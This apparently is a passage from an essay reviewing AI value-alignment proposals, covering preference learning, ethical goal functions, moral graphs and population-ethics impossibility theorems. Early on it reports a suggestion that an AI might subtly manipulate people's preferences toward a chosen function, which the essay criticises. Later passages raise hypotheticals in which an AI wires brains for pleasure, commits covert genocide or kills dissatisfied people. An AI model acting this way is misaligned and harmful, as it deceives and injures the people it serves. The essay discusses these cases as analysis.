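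Another commenter observed that preferences exist only in a model of a person, since the person is physically just a collection of atoms. Once designers have chosen a model and a procedure, they have nothing independent to check the result against. The commenter found this liberating, because designers could stop looking for people's "actual preferences" and instead model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely agreed, and suggested describing the result as a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties in what people want.

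Armstrong suggests that the designers set a few broad criteria, mainly that the function should avoid disasters, and run the procedure in artificial environments to see whether it behaves as they expect. He argues that even a rough approximation would rule out the worst outcomes. For example, an AI that had learned only that people dislike pain might end all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain, but most people's partial preferences clearly count against total loneliness. When a reader asked how anyone could be confident that even the ideal version captured what people care about, Armstrong pointed to the arguments in the agenda and said that more research was needed.

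Asking the person would be another check, but Armstrong doubts this would work. He expects people to reject almost any function that an AI presents as what they really prefer, because they dislike having values imposed on them. Involving them in building the function might help. He also suggested that if designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. A reader answered that people who discovered this would trust the AI less, and that it would be better to let them change the function and learn from the results. The reader has the stronger position, because if an AI may persuade people to accept the function, their acceptance no longer shows whether it suits them.

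Another objection comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone prefers. A reader feared that if one moral theory were true, Armstrong's procedure might apply it to only a small part of the future. Armstrong thinks this is very unlikely but said he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular theory. He aims for an adequate outcome because he doesn't think an optimal one exists.

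*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic reply, also questions how much of the structure people should build by hand. It compares its view to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to outperform methods built on human knowledge. Armstrong's division of preferences into world, identity and meta-preferences is an example of such knowledge. A comment on *Full toy model for preference learning* adds that people struggle to use one scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not notice. A procedure that took its weights from their answers would include their errors.

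### Values that do not share a scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the assumptions behind this approach. It identifies four, including the claim that an AI serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences, and argues that most approaches to alignment rely on at least two of them.

One criticism is that preferences don't capture the content of values. Calling an act cruel or loyal both describes and judges it, but a number records only the judgement. Another criticism is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale.

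Suppose Mira could become a nurse or a violinist and thinks neither career is better than the other. A hospital then offers nurses an extra £500 a year. She prefers nursing with the raise to nursing without it, but still does not think it better than being a violinist. If she had been indifferent between the two careers, the raise would have made her prefer nursing. She was therefore not indifferent, and no single utility function fits her preferences.

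A set of utility functions can represent Mira's view:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 10 | 8 |
| Nursing with the raise | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Violin | 8 | 10 |

She prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher. Both rank nursing with the raise above nursing without it, but they rank the violin differently. This rule describes her preferences accurately but often leaves two options unranked, so an AI acting for her would need a further rule to choose between them.

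Armstrong's procedure always gives an answer, but critics object that it does so by ranking options the person has not compared. Suppose someone prefers A to C and B to D, each with a weight of 1, and has no other preferences. Because the two pairs are unconnected, the procedure gives both the same average and assigns 0.5 to A and B and −0.5 to C and D. It therefore rates A above D by as much as it rates A above C, although the person never compared A with D and may be unable to.

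Armstrong could reply that people do manage to choose careers, and that some compromise is almost always available. Mira might work as a nurse and play in a quartet at weekends. This reply is good when the person can combine the options, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients cannot give it to both.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. A medical assistant, for example, might have to respect confidentiality without anyone calculating its utility. This approach avoids having to represent all of a person's preferences as a utility function, but it still requires aggregation, because the people affected will want different standards and need a fair way to choose among them.

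Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, extended the criticism by examining what alignment researchers mean by "values". They started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment and asked a list of questions about each, such as whether it treated values as measurable and whether it relied on utility theory.

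Most of the 94 papers used preferences in place of values, which they never defined. The researchers had not planned to check whether papers defined values, but added the question when they saw how few did. They also warn that developers increasingly replace human judges with language models, which leaves people fewer ways to contest the values a system adopts.

The sample is skewed towards this conclusion, since papers that cite work on learning from human preferences are likely to use preferences themselves. The researchers also did all the scoring themselves. But the finding matches several of the cases described earlier, in which a fitted weight on age or comfort stood for a value that nobody had asked people about directly. Armstrong is partly an exception, because he defines what he means by a preference and acknowledges that the definition is a choice.

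### Reconciling values in a moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, 2024) presents a method that uses no utility function. A language model interviews each participant about how an AI should respond to a particular request. It asks what the participant would pay attention to in that situation and why, and summarises the answer as a short description of a value. If the request is for advice about abortion, one value might be helping the person think through her own beliefs, and another might be making sure she has support from people she trusts.

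Participants then compare pairs of values and judge whether someone who moved from the first to the second would have become wiser in that situation. If enough agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form a moral graph, and the values they lead to guide the AI in that kind of situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. They report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although those people had no extra votes.

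This is much more testing than Armstrong's procedure had in his two demonstrations, but it mainly measures whether participants accept the results. People may feel well represented because an attentive interviewer described their values in flattering terms. The study also did not train a model on the graph, so it could not show whether participants would have approved of its advice.

Building the graph requires less information from people than building a utility function. They never have to say how much wiser one value is than another, and two values with no arrows between them can remain unranked, as Mira's two careers do. But the AI still has to respond to the woman who asked about abortion. If two unranked values lead to different advice, the designers have to add a rule for choosing between them, or have the AI explain both and leave the choice to her.

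## Ethical goal functions written down by a society

Armstrong wanted an AI to construct a utility function from one person's thoughts. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, proposed that a society should write the utility function and revise it regularly, as it does with its laws. They call this an ethical goal function, an idea that goes back to a 2018 paper by Peter Werkhoven, Kester and Mark Neerincx. The function is cardinal, and an AI system would choose the available action with the highest score.

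People could read an ethical goal function before the system acts and argue about its terms, which they can't do with the millions of weights in a neural network. According to Reed Mobility (2023), Reed and colleagues proposed in 2021 requiring self-driving vehicles to follow ethical goal functions.

### Why the action matters

Classical utilitarianism scores only the resulting state of the world, s′. Suppose one patient dies because no drug could save her, and another dies because a robot withheld an effective drug to save money. If s′ records only who is alive afterwards, both cases get the same score, although nearly everyone would judge the second more harshly.

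Aliman and Kester rely on dyadic morality, a theory developed by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. According to this theory, people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient (anyone acted upon). The better the act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. People from different cultures share the template but perceive harm in different acts. In one study, the time participants took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful. This fits the theory, though people may also call an act harmful because they already think it wrong.

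Someone who judges in this way needs to know who acted, what they did and what happened to the patient. Aliman and Kester therefore score the whole transition from a state s, through an action a, to a new state s′, as a particular person x sees it:

Uₓ(s, a, s′)

Aliman and Kester also argue from cybernetics, the study of control systems. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a system can cope with varied disturbances only if its responses are varied enough. Aliman and Kester imagine an attacker who looks for cases where the utility function's output differs from the public's judgment. If the function omits a distinction that people care about, such as killing versus failing to save, the attacker can find two cases that differ only in that respect. Adding the distinction to the function removes this weakness. The law doesn't specify which distinctions people care about, so Aliman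 and Kester look to psychology and neuroscience for a list.

A utilitarian could reply that a fuller description of the outcome would be enough. If s′ recorded how the patient died, a function of s′ alone could also penalise the robot. Whether the function's inputs include that information matters more than the notation.

### Whose reaction counts

In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), Aliman and Kester give another reason for including the observer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI with the goal of making people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. A broader definition of well-being that includes relationships and achievement as well as pleasure would rule out the electrodes, but it would still allow a secret genocide that leaves a few flourishing survivors who know nothing about it.

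People today would find that plan horrifying, but their horror has no effect if the function measures only the well-being of whoever is alive at the end. Aliman and Kester call this omission the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. To avoid it, they make each person's utility depend on that person's mental state:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

Here mₓ is person x's mental state when considering the transition. It depends on x's bodily sensations (Bₓ), past experience (Pₓ) and perception of the surroundings (Eₓ). The function vₓ turns that state into a number, using a scientific measure that x chooses. Aliman and Kester do not specify the measure, and they describe the whole formula as naive and simplified.

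Under the formula, the same person can score the same transition differently when tired or frightened. Aliman and Kester accept this because they think feeling is part of every moral judgement. They treat B, P and E as fixed while people are scoring, and would repeat the exercise regularly, as a democracy repeats elections.

Aliman and Kester call this framework augmented utilitarianism. An AI still maximises utility, but society decides what counts as utility, the reactions of the people doing the scoring are included, and technology such as virtual reality helps them imagine the future. They describe the framework as non-normative because it only specifies what a society should want from an AI if it wants to maximise expected utility. However, a society that adopts it has already accepted some disputed moral claims, including that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

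### Two citizens and a speed limit

Nobody could score every possible transition, so Aliman and Kester propose an approximation. Society agrees on a list of measurable parameters and on how it will later judge whether the function works. Each person then gives the parameters weights that add up to one, and chooses a preference function for each parameter, which may be a straight line or a curve. The societal function adds everything up:

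U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ × fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is a parameter or a cluster of correlated parameters, wₙᵢ is the weight that person n gives it, and fₙᵢ is that person's preference function. Laws can be included as constraints, and a panel of experts could set the weights on society's behalf.

Suppose an AI sets the speed limit on a ring road for a society of two, Eva and Omar. The parameters are safety and speed, each scored from 0 to 10. A limit of 30 scores 9 for safety and 4 for speed, and a limit of 50 scores 4 and 9. Eva's weights are 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on speed, and Omar's are 0.3 and 0.7.

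| | Limit of 30 | Limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5 |
| Omar, using the scores as they are | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5 |
| Total | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Omar, squaring the speed score | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 16 = 13.9 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 81 = 57.9 |
| Total with Eva | 22.4 | 62.4 |

The limit of 30 wins at first. Omar then decides each extra point of speed is worth more than the last, so he squares the speed score, which the method allows. His weights still add up to one, but the gap between his two utilities is now 11 times Eva's, and the limit of 50 wins. If he divided the squared scores by ten, so that they ran from 0 to 10 like the other scores, his utilities would be 3.8 and 6.9, and the limit of 30 would win again by 12.3 to 11.4.

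Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to a vote in which each person divides their vote among the parameters. Even when each person's weights add up to one, the votes are equal only if everyone's preference functions share a scale, and the method has no rule to ensure that. Giving every function the same range would be a reasonable rule, but it is also an interpersonal comparison.

The right-hand side of the formula contains only the parameters. Safety and speed both describe the outcome, so in this example the sum depends only on s′, which Aliman and Kester wanted to avoid. Their formula depends on the action only if society includes a parameter about it, such as whether the AI consulted the residents.

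They also hope that moral disagreement will shrink. In a thought experiment, they suggest that if AI systems and people all worked to promote one another's well-being, everyone's experiences would become more alike and their moral judgements might too, which would make the function easier to write. But contented people still disagree about abortion and eating meat, so a society should not rely on disagreement shrinking.

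### Checks before and after deployment

People are bad at predicting how much they will like a future situation. Before an AI system goes into use, Aliman and Kester would therefore let members of society experience its possible effects through films, audio stories or virtual reality. Researchers would measure how pleasant or unpleasant each person felt from moment to moment and add up the results:

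simulated utility of (s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt

Iₙ(t) is how good or bad person n feels at time t, and the integral runs from the start of the simulation to its end.

Adding up feelings over time rewards long happy endings. A viewer who feels −2 for 30 seconds and then +1 for 90 seconds contributes −60 + 90 = 30. Another minute of the same ending raises the figure to 90, although the AI's action has not changed. Making simulations equal in length would remove the simplest form of this problem, but editing would still affect the total. Discomfort also differs from disapproval, since a film of a life-saving amputation is unpleasant to watch even for viewers who approve of the operation.

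After deployment, society would judge the function by the measure it chose in advance, such as people's well-being or their satisfaction with the AI over time, and then update the function. Choosing the measure early prevents anyone from picking one later that makes the function look good. But satisfaction might rise because the AI had become more reliable or the economy had grown, and the plan has no comparison group to reveal this.

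Aliman and Kester report no experiment and leave the first ones to future work.

### A goal function from 87 participants

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) later carried out some of that work in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and kept the answers of 87. Each participant read 24 dilemmas and chose one of two actions by an automated vehicle, or neither. The actions differed in physical and psychological harm, the victim's responsibility and stage of life, legality, and environmental damage.

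The resulting goal function has two steps. First, if one action would cause at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful action. Otherwise, it compares weighted sums of the six attributes, with one set of weights for severe cases and another for mild ones. The questionnaire included no choices between a mild case and a severe one, so the answers don't test the first step. The researchers based that step on a pilot study.

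Some of the weights have odd consequences. In severe cases, a serious injury has a weight of 0.46, a death −0.70 and a severe violation of the law −1.87. An action that seriously injures someone and severely breaks the law therefore scores −1.41. A legal action that kills someone scores −0.70, so the function ranks it higher if the two are otherwise alike. The participants would probably not endorse this, since all of them said that physical harm should always count, and 21 per cent said that legality never should. The fitted weights were so strongly correlated that the data may not have separated them properly, and Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several before testing accuracy. Because the function is explicit, readers can find results like this and object to them.

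The simplified function correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of held-out choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants often disagreed (their agreement was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no single set of weights could have predicted everyone well. Aliman and Kester's formula gives each citizen their own weights, which this study did not estimate. Only 19 per cent of participants were sure that the six attributes covered everything relevant, and some said they might answer differently another time.

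Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, examined how the presentation of a dilemma affects people's judgements. They showed drawings of traffic scenarios to 103 participants and 3D animations of the same scenarios to 101 others, and asked how relevant various attributes were on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Drawings | Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's moral responsibility, when harm was likely | 3.12 | 3.55 |
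| Physical harm, when harm was unlikely | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| Damage to the car, when harm was unlikely | 3.81 | 3.11 |

Gros and colleagues conclude that animations make people more utilitarian. People who saw animations were less concerned about the car, which fits that conclusion, but they also gave more weight to a victim's social status, which fits it less well. The two groups took part about a year apart, so they may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, it complicates the plan to check goal functions with simulated futures, because whoever chooses the medium would also influence how people judge those futures.

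The integral requires measuring people's feelings during a simulation, which neither study did. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), a doctoral thesis, brings this research together and outlines how cars might use the function. It treats regular updating as a basis for further work and does not report a road trial.

### Hibbard's average of modelled people

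In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that people can't write their values down accurately. He cites an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photo, and many explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard also points out that translation software improved when it learned from large samples of real language instead of following rules written by linguists. He expects learning to work better than written rules for values too.

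He proposes two AI systems. The first only observes people, including their conversations with personal assistants, and learns a detailed model of each person. The second system acts. To score a possible future, it inputs a simulation of that future to each person's model, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. The score is the average of these numbers.

The models represent people as they are today, so the AI can't improve its score by altering their brains to make them easier to please. Aliman and Kester count the reactions of present people for much the same reason. Hibbard also keeps the dead in the average with a score of zero, because removing them could give the AI a reason to kill dissatisfied people.

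The limits of 0 and 1 would have stopped Omar from overwhelming Eva by squaring his scores. Hibbard compares them to the principle of one person, one vote. He admits there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's utilities, but thinks the alternative is to let one person's values rule everyone.

Even within these limits, people who use the whole scale have more influence. Suppose two people each rate option X at 0.6 and option Y at 0.5, while a third rates X at 0 and Y at 1. The averages are 0.40 for X and 0.67 for Y, so Y wins although two of the three prefer X. The third person may feel more strongly, or may just tend to give extreme ratings.

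Hibbard prefers a version in which raising a low score counts for more than raising a high one. This tends to favour options that leave nobody much worse off than the rest, as does multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them. He rejects the stricter rule of maximising the lowest score, partly because one inconsolable person could then prevent the AI from improving anything.

The photo experiment is a good reason to doubt people's explanations, but it doesn't show that a learned model would be more faithful. Bilingual readers can check a translation, but to check a prediction of how someone would rate a distant future, researchers would have to ask that person, and Hibbard expects far too many futures for anyone to rate. His system would also need to observe people closely, which he acknowledges is intrusive, and nobody could compute its equations exactly with the resources available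 in the universe.

### An argument against any utility function

Both proposals give every option a number. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have such a function at all. His argument uses impossibility theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. A simplified example shows the problem:

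| Population | Members and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion people at 101, and 9,990 billion at 1 |
| Z | 10,000 billion people at 3 |

Any welfare above zero means a life worth living. Many people find each of these judgements plausible:

- A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living;
- Z is better than A+, because the same number of people have more welfare in total and share it equally;
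- A is better than Z, because a huge number of barely worthwhile lives does not make up for the loss of 10 billion excellent ones.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the denial of the third judgement the repugnant conclusion. The three judgements form a cycle, so no utility function can satisfy them all. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that a set of weaker conditions, which are harder to reject, also conflict.

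Learning the function from people does not solve this, because a learned function also ranks the three populations, so it contradicts at least one of the judgements. Eckersley instead suggests that an AI could leave some outcomes unranked, or spread its confidence over several rankings. If it spreads its confidence, the theorems set a minimum for its uncertainty. Every ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n judgements, the minimum is 1/n.

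An uncertain AI must still act, although its uncertainty could be a reason to consult people first. Someone can also avoid the problem by giving up one of the judgements, as some philosophers do when they accept the repugnant conclusion. The theorems matter less for a system that sets speed limits than for one that plans humanity's long-term future.

### Does scoring transitions escape the theorem?

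Aliman and Kester say that such theorems do not apply to functions that depend on the mental states of the people doing the ranking. The ranking of A and Z then depends on which world those people start in. People in a world like A may find a policy that leads to Z repugnant. But people in a world that already resembles Z might find it repugnant to prefer a policy leading to A, since reaching A could require almost all of them to die out.

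They are right that a theorem about a single ranking of outcomes does not exclude different rankings from different starting points. But suppose the starting state s is today's world and the action a is a policy that could lead to A, A+ or Z, depending on chance. The societal function gives each of the three transitions a number, and a ranking by number cannot be cyclic. If people today accept all three judgements about these transitions, the function must contradict at least one. Adding up more people's utilities does not help, because each transition still gets a single number, and neither does letting a different action lead to each population, because the AI still has three numbers to compare.

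Aliman and Kester could answer that people who judge from one particular world will not accept all three judgements. The inhabitants of A, for instance, might not see adding trillions of strangers as an improvement. A survey could test this. But Aliman and Kester would then avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions, and a function of outcomes alone could do the same.

Rankings that change with the starting point can also lead a society to a world it did not want. Suppose the people in A rank A+ first, A second and Z last. The AI takes them to A+, where nearly everybody has a welfare of 1 and would prefer Z. After the next regular update, the AI takes them to Z. To prevent this, the people in A would have to turn down A+, although they prefer it, or stop later generations from changing the goal function. Hibbard, who also wants regular updates, compares the second option to running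 today's world on the prejudices of past centuries.
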